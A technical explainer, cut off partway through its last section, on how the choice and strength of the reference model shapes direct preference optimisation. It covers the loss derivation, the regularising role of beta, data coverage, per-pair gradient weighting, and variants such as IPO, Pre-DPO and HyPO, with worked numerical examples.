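# How the strength of the reference model affects direct preference optimisation

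## What the reference model is and what "stronger" means

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on comparisons between pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established way of fitting a model to human judgements. In *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject, Lambert recalls that practitioners took until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked, and that open models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2 then prompted much more research.

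DPO trains one language model while a second, the reference model, stays fixed. The training formula measures changes in the first model against the reference. In most published work, the reference is a copy of the first model taken when training began.

### The loss and its parts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, and write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text. They then do supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training it on example requests with good answers to raise the probability of those answers. The SFT model is usually the initial policy, the model DPO starts from.

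SFT data contains good answers but no worse ones to contrast them with, so preference pairs are used to supply the contrast. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A person or an AI system has judged $y_w$ to be better than $y_l$.

To turn such judgements into a training signal, Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

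$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference:

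$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from the policy $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference, and Lambert warns that the policy can then over-optimise.

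DPO aims at the same objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Its inventors showed that one can write the reward in terms of the policy and the reference, which leaves a single loss to minimise over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, β times the log of the policy's probability for a response over the reference's probability for it:

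$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

A response has a positive implicit reward when the trained model gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. The rest of the formula is again the Bradley-Terry model, with implicit rewards replacing those from a separate reward model. The formula has no KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model.

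Regrouping the same four probabilities makes the reference's part easier to see. Call the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one a margin. The policy has a margin on each pair, and so does the reference, and the loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\text{policy margin} - \text{reference margin}]\big).$$

Lambert's code follows this form. It computes the two margins, takes their difference, multiplies it by β, and applies the log of the logistic function. The reference model therefore contributes one number per pair, its margin. It generates no text during training and its margins never change, so a developer can compute them all in advance.

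Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, a margin of −10. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the two margins cancel and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, whatever the value of β. If training then raises the policy's margin to −6, the difference between the margins is 4. With β at 0.1, the input to the logistic function is 0.4, and the loss falls to about 0.51. The implicit reward is now higher for the chosen response, but the policy still gives the rejected response roughly 400 times the probability of the chosen one. The loss depends on the policy's margin relative to the reference's, so it can fall even while the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order.

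### Who wrote the responses, and where the reference comes from

Every DPO run involves one or more models that wrote the responses, an initial policy, and a reference. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the SFT model fills all three roles. It writes two responses to each prompt, people compare them, and training starts from the same SFT model, with a frozen copy as the reference. One setup in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) is similar. Llama-3-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, wrote eight responses to each prompt, a small ranking model picked the best and the worst, and the same Llama model was both the initial policy and the first reference.

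Most people who use DPO, though, download a public dataset and may have no access to the model that wrote its responses. For this case, the original paper recommends making a reference by maximising the likelihood of the chosen responses, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on them. The paper says this reduces the mismatch between the true source of the data, which is unavailable, and the reference used in the loss. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses may well improve the model too, but the argument depends on the reference being close to the distribution that produced the data, not on how well it answers.

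Later practice settled on a more convenient choice of reference. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) notes that the reference is typically the SFT model that DPO is about to improve, wherever the data came from. In this report, "self-reference" means this standard arrangement.

Most experiments on the reference model use the same dataset, *UltraFeedback*, which shows how far the reference can depart from the original recipe. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it from 63,967 instructions taken from six public sources. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each instruction, giving 255,864 answers in all. The pool ranges from GPT-4 and Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, seeing all four answers to an instruction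 together to keep its scoring consistent.

DPO trains on pairs of responses, so the developers of Zephyr turned the scores into pairs. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. The quality gap therefore varies widely between pairs, and some pairs contain two nearly equal answers. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on this data, neither the initial policy nor the reference had written any of the responses. They describe this training as distillation from more capable models, since much of what the policy learns is to write more like the better models in the pool.

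### How researchers score a model

In this report, a stronger reference model is one that scores higher than the initial policy on the same benchmark used to evaluate the trained model. In the experiments on reference models, that benchmark is usually AlpacaEval 2 and sometimes Arena-Hard. Both use one language model to judge the answers of another.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

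Raw win rates are seriously flawed because the judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be either concise or as detailed as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the model's win rate would have been if its answers had matched the baseline's in length. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

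Arena-Hard has fewer and harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started from 200,000 user prompts sent to Chatbot Arena, used GPT-4 Turbo to rate them for qualities such as specificity and required expertise, and kept 500. The judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. By its designers' measure, Arena-Hard separates models a little better than AlpacaEval 2. Among 20 leading models, 87.4% of pairs had non-overlapping confidence intervals, against 83.2% on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Two DPO runs from the same initial policy are likely to be much closer in quality than two of those models, and so harder to tell apart.

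Gorbatovski and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for the length-controlled win rates of their trained 8-billion-parameter models, and 1.0 to 1.5 points for the raw win rates. Their Arena-Hard scores have 95% intervals of roughly two points either way. If the errors in two length-controlled scores were independent, the difference between the scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and a gain would have to exceed about 2.3 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. That threshold may be a little strict, because both models answer the same instructions and part of the error should cancel. But the 0.8 points applies to the score of one finished model, and repeating the training with another random seed could shift the result further. Researchers also often try several values of β and report the best, which biases the reported score upward.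 A gain of less than a point from a single run is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

Another problem is that GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback and a later version of GPT-4 judges the benchmark, so some of the apparent improvement may be closer agreement with GPT-4's verdicts. Adding more prompts would not fix this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges favour their own outputs and are not very consistent, and they ran no human evaluation. Dubois and colleagues found that five models stayed in the same order when Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large replaced the judge. This offers some reassurance about the ranking of quite different models, but it does not settle what a two-point difference between closely related models means.

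### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark tests the answers a model writes, whereas the DPO loss uses the probabilities that the reference model assigns to answers other models wrote. A model can write good answers and still be poor at assigning these probabilities.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured this second ability directly as ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which a model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Reference models rarely did well on the common datasets. Fine-tuning them on the chosen responses, as the original DPO paper advises, hardly helped, which is unsurprising because that training doesn't use the rejected responses. Preference-trained models did little better, and most scored below 60%. Zephyr's DPO-trained version scored 42%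 on one set of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Length explains part of the problem, because chosen responses tend to be longer and every extra word lowers the probability of the whole response. With probabilities adjusted for length, Zephyr scored 54%.

The two abilities can even diverge during training. Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with two settings of β, and the run that ranked more held-out pairs correctly (70.4% against 60.5%) scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 (12.36 against 16.25). Chen and colleagues found that in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training, but then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Picking a reference model by its benchmark score therefore gives little control over its margins.

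Still, the usual reference is the model the developer wants to improve, and the objective behind DPO penalises every departure from it, including improvements. Liu and colleagues argue that this could limit how good the result can be, and they found cases in which a stronger reference helped. Would a better reference help in general, and does "better" mean a model that writes better answers, ranks the pairs better, or is simply closer to the policy?

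## Why the reference acts as a regulariser

In the ideal theory of DPO, the trained policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted towards high-reward responses. The parameter β controls how strong the reweighting is. Most of the reference's strengths and weaknesses survive when β is large, but they mostly disappear as it gets small.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising distance from the reference. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from the reference may favour responses that the reward model scores wrongly. The penalty also keeps the policy's answers varied, whereas maximising reward alone would concentrate them on a few high-scoring ones.

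### From the objective to the loss

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Both terms of the RLHF objective, the expected reward and the KL penalty, are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the quantity in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z$, turns it into a proper distribution:

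$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

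$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Since $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ can then be written in terms of only the optimal policy and the reference. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss.

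Subtracting the reward formula for the two responses also shows what the optimum does to a preference pair:

$$\text{policy margin} = \text{reference margin} + \frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Training adds the reward gap, divided by β, to the reference's full margin. If the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.1, training adds 10. A reference with a margin of −10 then leads to a policy that gives both responses the same probability, while a reference with a margin of −4 leads to a policy that favours the chosen response by a margin of 6.

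Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward function using any reference that gives every response some probability, up to a per-prompt constant that does not affect preferences. With a sufficiently flexible policy, the lowest achievable DPO loss is therefore the same for every such reference. Training with two different references can fit the preferences equally well and still produce very different policies, so a low training loss is not evidence that the reference is good.

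The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when they do not. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, and 73% prefer B to C. Under the model, each preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, and 88% of people should prefer A to C. If only 73% do, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, and the paper shows that a larger model cannot remove the resulting error. A different reference would not remove it either, because the differences in its log-probabilities from A to B, B to C and C back to A also sum to zero.

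### What a better reference is worth

The optimal value of the objective is $\beta\log Z$, which one can also write as

$$\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

This expression measures how good a reference is for a given reward and β. When β is very large, the expression approaches the reference's average reward, so the best choice is a reference that usually gives good answers. When β is very small, the expression approaches the highest reward among the responses to which the reference gives any probability, and the average hardly matters.

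For example, suppose three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. A weak reference gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and a strong one gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Because only A has a nonzero reward, and that reward is 1, a policy's expected reward equals the probability it gives A.

With β at 1, the optimum multiplies A's probability by $e$, about 2.7, and then rescales all three probabilities to sum to 1. A ends at 0.23 from the weak reference and 0.64 from the strong one, so the gap between them grows from 30 percentage points to 41. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and A ends above 0.999 from either reference. A developer who trusted the reward completely would therefore choose a small β, and the choice of reference would matter little.

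Now suppose the reward learned from the data wrongly gives C a value of 1.2 instead of 0. With β at 1, the probability of A ends at 0.15 with the weak reference and 0.51 with the strong one. With β at 0.1, most of the probability goes to C, 0.96 with the weak reference and 0.79 with the strong one, and both policies are worse than their references.

| Probability of A, the only good response | Weak reference | Strong reference |
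|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Correct reward, β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Correct reward, β = 0.1 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Wrong reward for C, β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Wrong reward for C, β = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Tuning β helps only a little here. With the wrong reward, the best β is about 0.5 for both references, which gives A a probability of 0.16 with one and 0.53 with the other. β has to stay fairly large because the reward contains errors, and when β is large, the strength of the reference matters a great deal.

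These formulas depend on the reward and β only through their ratio. In real training nobody knows the scale of the true reward, so the example's values of β can't be compared directly with those used in practice.

### Whether the reference sets a ceiling

The reference does limit the trained model at a fixed β. Liu and colleagues call this limit a "performance ceiling", and it can be calculated. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that if rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about $e^{R/\beta}$. If $R$ and β are both 1, a response that the reference produces once in 1,000 attempts can become no more common than about once in 370.

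The ceiling rises quickly as β falls, though. Suppose good responses have a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the reference gives the good ones a combined probability of $p$. The good responses make up at least half of the optimal policy's output when β is at most $1/\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. This threshold is 0.46 when $p$ is one in ten and 0.072 when $p$ is one in a million, so if good responses are 100,000 times rarer, β only has to be about six times smaller. A response stays out of reach at every β only if the reference gives it zero probability.

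A weak reference makes good responses harder to reach, but the objective does not impose a strict ceiling. Reaching them requires a small β, which also amplifies any error in the reward.

Liu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Their Mistral model scored 7.57 on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO. With that model as the reference, DPO raised the score to 14.03 at a β of 0.1 and 16.25 at 0.01, so the reference did not keep the policy from outperforming it. At 0.005 the score fell to 12.36. The 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model rose from 8.50 to 10.46 at a β of 0.02, but it dropped below its starting score at 0.01, and its output degenerated at 0.005.

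Wrong rewards may not be the only cause of these collapses. Liu and colleagues found that a small β produced extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's text, and they suspect these changes make the model unstable. Either cause would stop a developer from lowering β far enough to make the reference irrelevant.

### Labels that always point one way

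All of this assumes that the rewards are finite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) shows that this assumption easily fails in DPO. If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley-Terry model can match the 100% preference only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives $y'$ a probability of zero, whatever the reference gave it and however large β is. In the margin formula above, a finite reference margin makes no difference when the reward gap is infinite.

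Unanimous preferences are common in datasets, though they may be rare among people. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first of two responses. Three raters would all choose it about half the time, and a single rater's choice is always unanimous. Each individual pair in UltraFeedback also has a label that favours only one response, because GPT-4 scored each answer once. Wills and colleagues state the general result that the function minimising the DPO loss is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite wherever the label is certain.

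RLHF uses the same preference labels as DPO but is less vulnerable when they are unanimous. Developers usually regularise its separate reward model, which keeps the rewards finite so that the KL penalty can balance them. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this accidental underfitting of the reward explains much of RLHF's robustness. They also prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, but the proof requires the loss to have a finite minimum, which it lacks when labels are unanimous.

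In one of their small tests, a policy chose among three actions, and the dataset held one comparison for each pair. The first action won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on that action at every β they tried, in ten runs with different random seeds. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), stayed closer to the uniform reference when β was large.

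IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. For each pair, it trains the policy margin towards a fixed target:

$$\text{policy margin} = \text{reference margin} + \frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

At a β of 0.1, IPO's target is 5 above the reference margin, and going past it increases the loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that IPO's squared error keeps the policy's log-ratios near the reference's, whereas minimising the DPO loss on a finite dataset does not.

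This may matter less for a language model. The three-action policy had a separate adjustable number for each action and trained until it converged. A language model shares its parameters across tens of thousands of prompts, so pushing one pair's margin up can push another's down. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that the effect still needed testing on language models. Their result shows where DPO would end up if training went on for ever, but developers usually stop well short of that, after one to three passes through the data.

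Stopping early preserves β's influence. If a run ends when the loss on a typical pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.5, the policy margin is about 4 above the reference margin at a β of 0.1, and about 43 above it at a β of 0.01. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference, as long as training stops at a similar loss.

Stopping training early keeps a policy near its starting point. In the standard setup the policy starts at the reference, so stopping early also keeps it near the reference. With an external reference, a separately trained model, the policy starts somewhere else, and a short run leaves it near its own initial state. The external reference then acts mostly through the weight it gives to each training pair, so it is misleading to think of it as holding the policy close to the stronger model.

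### Responses that are missing from the data

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective applies to every response the policy might write, whereas the DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises both DPO and IPO on this point, arguing that many different policies can have the right ratios, so the optimum is not unique and the KL term does not regularise the policy as intended.

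Suppose the reference gives three responses equal probability, the dataset compares only the first two, and 73% of labels favour the first. With β at 1, the loss is lowest when the first response is $e$ times as probable as the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33 has this ratio, and so does one with 0.073, 0.027 and 0.90, which gives most of its probability to the response that nobody judged. The two policies have the same DPO loss, although the second is much further from the reference.

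Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to IPO. The optimal policy is unique if the data can contain every response to which the reference gives nonzero probability. No real dataset comes close to covering all of these responses, so which of the tied policies a run produces depends on how the model generalises from its training data.

For the same reason, a low DPO loss is weak evidence of a good policy. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as the share of pairs for which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected response's is higher under the policy than under the reference. They prove that a policy with a nearly minimal DPO loss has a nearly optimal score on this measure. However, a policy can score perfectly even when it still ranks the rejected response first and both responses have lost probability to something outside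 the dataset. Because the measure is relative to the reference, policies trained with a weak reference and with a strong one can both score perfectly.

### Coverage

How many preference pairs does it take to learn a good policy when the data leave gaps? Theorists approach this through coverage, the extent to which the data contain the responses that a good policy would give. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient

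$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where a low value means good coverage. For a policy that always gives the same response, the coefficient is 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference. In the three-response example, always answering A has a coefficient of 10 under the weak reference and 2.5 under the strong one.

Their theory assumes that the reference model wrote every response in the dataset, so a reward fitted to the data is accurate, on average, for responses like the reference's own. They prove that the reward's error on another policy's responses can grow with the square root of that policy's coefficient. This result quantifies Rafailov and colleagues' first reason for having a penalty.

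An ideal method would need good coverage only of the policy it is trying to match. DPO falls short of this. Huang and colleagues cite results by Zhu and colleagues (2023) and Song and colleagues (2024) showing that the data DPO needs grow with the worst coverage of any policy it might choose, even when the data cover the target policy well. (The first of these results concerns a simplified class of policies.)

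They illustrate the failure with four responses. When the dataset has 100 pairs, the reference gives probability 0.5 to a safe response worth 0.5 and 0.49 to a response worth 0. It gives 0.005 to each of two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the learner cannot tell which of them is good and may guess wrong.

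With β at 0.05, the DPO optimum raises the probability of the worthless rare response from 0.5% to 99.5%. When β is small, the policy also gives every response in the dataset less probability than the reference did, because that probability has moved to the unseen response. With β at 1, the policy stays so close to the reference that it gives the safe response only 62% of the time. The best compromise is a β slightly above 0.2, which gives the safe response about 83% of the time. As the dataset grows and the rare responses become rarer, the error at DPO's best β shrinks exponentially more slowly than the error of the method that Huang and colleagues propose.

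Chi-squared preference optimisation changes one line of DPO. DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, and this method adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. The change adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when the policy gives high probability to responses that are rare under the reference. With a reward range of 1 and β at 0.1, a response's probability can grow about 22,000-fold under the KL penalty and about 11-fold, up to a constant, under the combined penalty.

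For this modified method, they prove that the number of pairs needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of any target policy's reward grows in proportion to $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the target's coefficient. Matching "always answer A" would take about four times as many pairs with the weak reference as with the strong one. The reference is itself a possible target, with a coefficient of 1, so the trained policy should never be much worse than the reference. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the ideal solution and that β is chosen to suit the target. Its constants also grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the result is more useful for estimating how the number of pairs scales than for estimating the number itself.

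Good coverage is also different from a high benchmark score. For example, a cautious reference might give an answer worth 0.8 in 99% of cases and the best answer, worth 1, in the remaining 1%, while an erratic one splits its output evenly between the best answer and a worthless one. The cautious reference has the higher benchmark score, averaging 0.80 against 0.50. With the correct reward and β at 1, it also leads to the better policy, worth 0.80 against 0.73. With β at 0.1, the erratic reference leads to the better policy, worth almost 1.00 against 0.81. The best answer has a coverage coefficient of 100 under the cautious reference and 2 under the erratic one.

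Huang and colleagues' theorem applies to a reference model that also generated the responses in the dataset, as in the original DPO recipe. Most experiments with stronger references keep the UltraFeedback dataset and change only the reference model in the loss. This changes the reference margins but adds no evidence about responses missing from the dataset.

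## How the reference weights each training pair

The reference affects the DPO loss only through its margins, so a stronger reference can help only by changing them. The policy learns more from a pair when the reference margin is higher. Researchers disagree about which pairs should get more weight.

### The gradient

Call the policy margin on a pair $m_\theta$ and the reference margin $m_{\text{ref}}$. The loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z = \beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and $z$ rises by β for each unit that the policy margin rises. The reference margin is a constant, so the chain rule gives

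$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\;\underbrace{\sigma\big(\beta\,[m_{\text{ref}} - m_\theta]\big)}_{\text{pair weight}}\;\nabla_\theta m_\theta .$$

The last factor is the direction in the model's parameters that raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. It does not depend on the reference. The reference affects only the pair weight, a number between 0 and 1, which is why Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, call the reference a "data weight adjuster". The weight equals $1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$, so a pair with a loss of 0.69 has a weight of 0.5, and when its loss falls to 0.5, its weight falls to 0.39.

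Under self-reference, the policy's and reference's margins cancel at the start, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5 and β initially only scales the whole gradient. With any other reference, the weights vary between pairs from the first step, and β determines by how much. A response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, so two models' margins can differ by tens or hundreds on long responses.

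| Reference margin minus policy margin | Pair weight at β = 0.01 | Pair weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| −100 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |

When β is 0.01, a pair with a gap of 100 gets 2.7 times the weight of a pair with a gap of −100. When β is 0.1, it gets about 22,000 times the weight. The policy then learns practically nothing from the pair with the negative gap at first, so changing the reference is similar to choosing which subset of the data to train on.

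The weights change as the policy learns. A pair with a gap of 100 keeps a high weight until the policy has closed most of the gap, and its weight falls to 0.5 when the policy and reference margins are equal. After that, the weight falls more slowly if β is smaller. It reaches 0.1 when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin by 22 at a β of 0.1, and by 220 at a β of 0.01.

### Why the weights matter

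If every pair had its own parameters, the weight on each pair would affect only how fast the policy learned it. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) solves this case. With clean labels, the policy margin grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of training time, so a different reference would only slow or speed up this growth.

In a language model, the pairs share parameters. In Xu and colleagues' equation, the rate at which one pair's margin changes is a sum over all the pairs in the dataset. Each pair contributes its own weight multiplied by the overlap between its gradient and that of the pair whose margin is changing. Once the policy has learned the easy pairs, their weights approach zero and the hard pairs dominate the sum. If the hard pairs' gradients oppose those of the easy pairs, the margins on the easy pairs start to fall.

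The reference can therefore change what a model learns in one pass through the data, even when two references allow an equally low loss in the ideal theory. Xu and colleagues found the predicted growth curves in five model families, but they had to fit a separate constant for each dataset size. Their experiments therefore support the predicted shape of the curves more than the predicted speed of growth.

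### Less weight for pairs the policy cannot learn

Pan and colleagues object that standard DPO starts by weighting all training pairs equally. Earlier work had found that weighting examples unequally can improve learning, and they cite a concurrent result by Gao and colleagues (2025) that avoiding overly difficult examples helps preference training. Pan and colleagues want a reference that gives more weight to pairs the policy can learn and less to pairs that conflict with the rest of its training.

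One way to get a guiding reference is to train the initial policy on the preference data, keep the result as the reference, and start again from the initial policy. Each pair's weight at the start of the second run depends on how far the first run moved that pair's margin. Suppose the first run raised the margin on one pair by 40 and lowered it on another by 20. With β at 0.1, their weights start at 0.98 and 0.12. With β at 0.01, they start much closer together, at 0.60 and 0.45.

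When the first run is also DPO with the same β, a pair's starting weight in the second run is exactly 1 minus its final weight in the first. The second run therefore starts by giving the most weight to the pairs that the first had nearly finished learning and the least to those it failed to fit.

This policy is sensible if the failures are mostly wrong labels or pairs too hard for the model, but less so if the first run was too short to learn good pairs. "Learnable" here means whatever the first run happened to learn, including any shortcuts such as a preference for longer answers. Pan and colleagues report an encouraging average gain of 2.5 points in length-controlled win rate, but the score alone can't show that the reweighting worked for the reason they give.

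The account also fits a guiding reference better than an external one. A guiding reference starts from the same model as the policy and has trained on the same pairs, so its margins help indicate what the policy can learn from them. An external reference is trained separately, and its margins reflect that training. They may still favour useful pairs, but the argument doesn't guarantee that they will.

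### More weight for pairs the reference gets wrong

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (ICLR 2026), Yuan, Yu and colleagues attribute the problem to "pessimistic" pairs, where the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability and so has a negative margin. On such a pair, the policy's margin can exceed the reference's while the policy still ranks the two responses in the wrong order, and the pair's weight then starts to fall too soon.

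In Yuan and colleagues' example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1. The weight is $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12, although the policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. They call this premature satisfaction and argue that it matters because the trained model generates text from its own probabilities, without subtracting the reference. They cite a finding that after DPO the implicit rewards and the policy's own probabilities order a pair the same way only about half the time.

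The blog post *Continued musing on DPO* describes an extreme form of the problem, in which the reference margin is multiplied by a large coefficient. The policy then learns from pairs that the reference ranks correctly, and learns nothing from pairs that both models rank incorrectly. With a coefficient of zero, the policy learns from exactly the pairs it ranks incorrectly itself. Ordinary DPO lies between these cases, because the two margins have equal coefficients and a pair that both models rank incorrectly still starts with a weight of 0.5.

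The severity of premature satisfaction depends heavily on β. With the same margins of −3 for the reference and −1 for the policy, but β at 0.01 instead of 1, the weight would be 0.495, barely below its starting value of 0.5. The policy's margin would have to exceed the reference's by 200, say −100 against −300, to bring the weight down to 0.12. Many DPO runs use a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the example with β at 1 overstates the usual effect for margins of that size.

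On this account, a stronger reference helps because it is pessimistic about fewer pairs. To check, Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on the whole UltraFeedback training set for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the raw pre-trained model, an SFT model trained on 200,000 chat conversations, and a model trained further with SimPO. SimPO is a preference method that has no reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. The stronger versions had higher margins overall and were pessimistic less often, but even the SimPO-trained model was pessimistic on about 45% of the pairs.

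The 45% figure is based on the log-probability of the whole response, which tends to be lower for longer responses. Suppose a chosen response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a rejected one has 200 tokens with an average of −1.2. The totals are −300 and −240, so the margin is −60 and the pair counts as pessimistic, even though the model ranks it correctly by the per-token measure that SimPO trains on. Chosen responses in these datasets tend to be longer, so some of the 45% probably reflects length rather than a mistaken judgement of quality. The 45% is still the right figure for DPO, because DPO's loss also uses whole-response probabilities.

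### Setting negative reference margins to zero

If 45% of pairs stay pessimistic under a much better reference, then finding better references can't remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues change the loss instead. Their method, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces the reference margin with zero wherever it is negative:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[m_\theta - \max(0,\, m_{\text{ref}})]\big).$$

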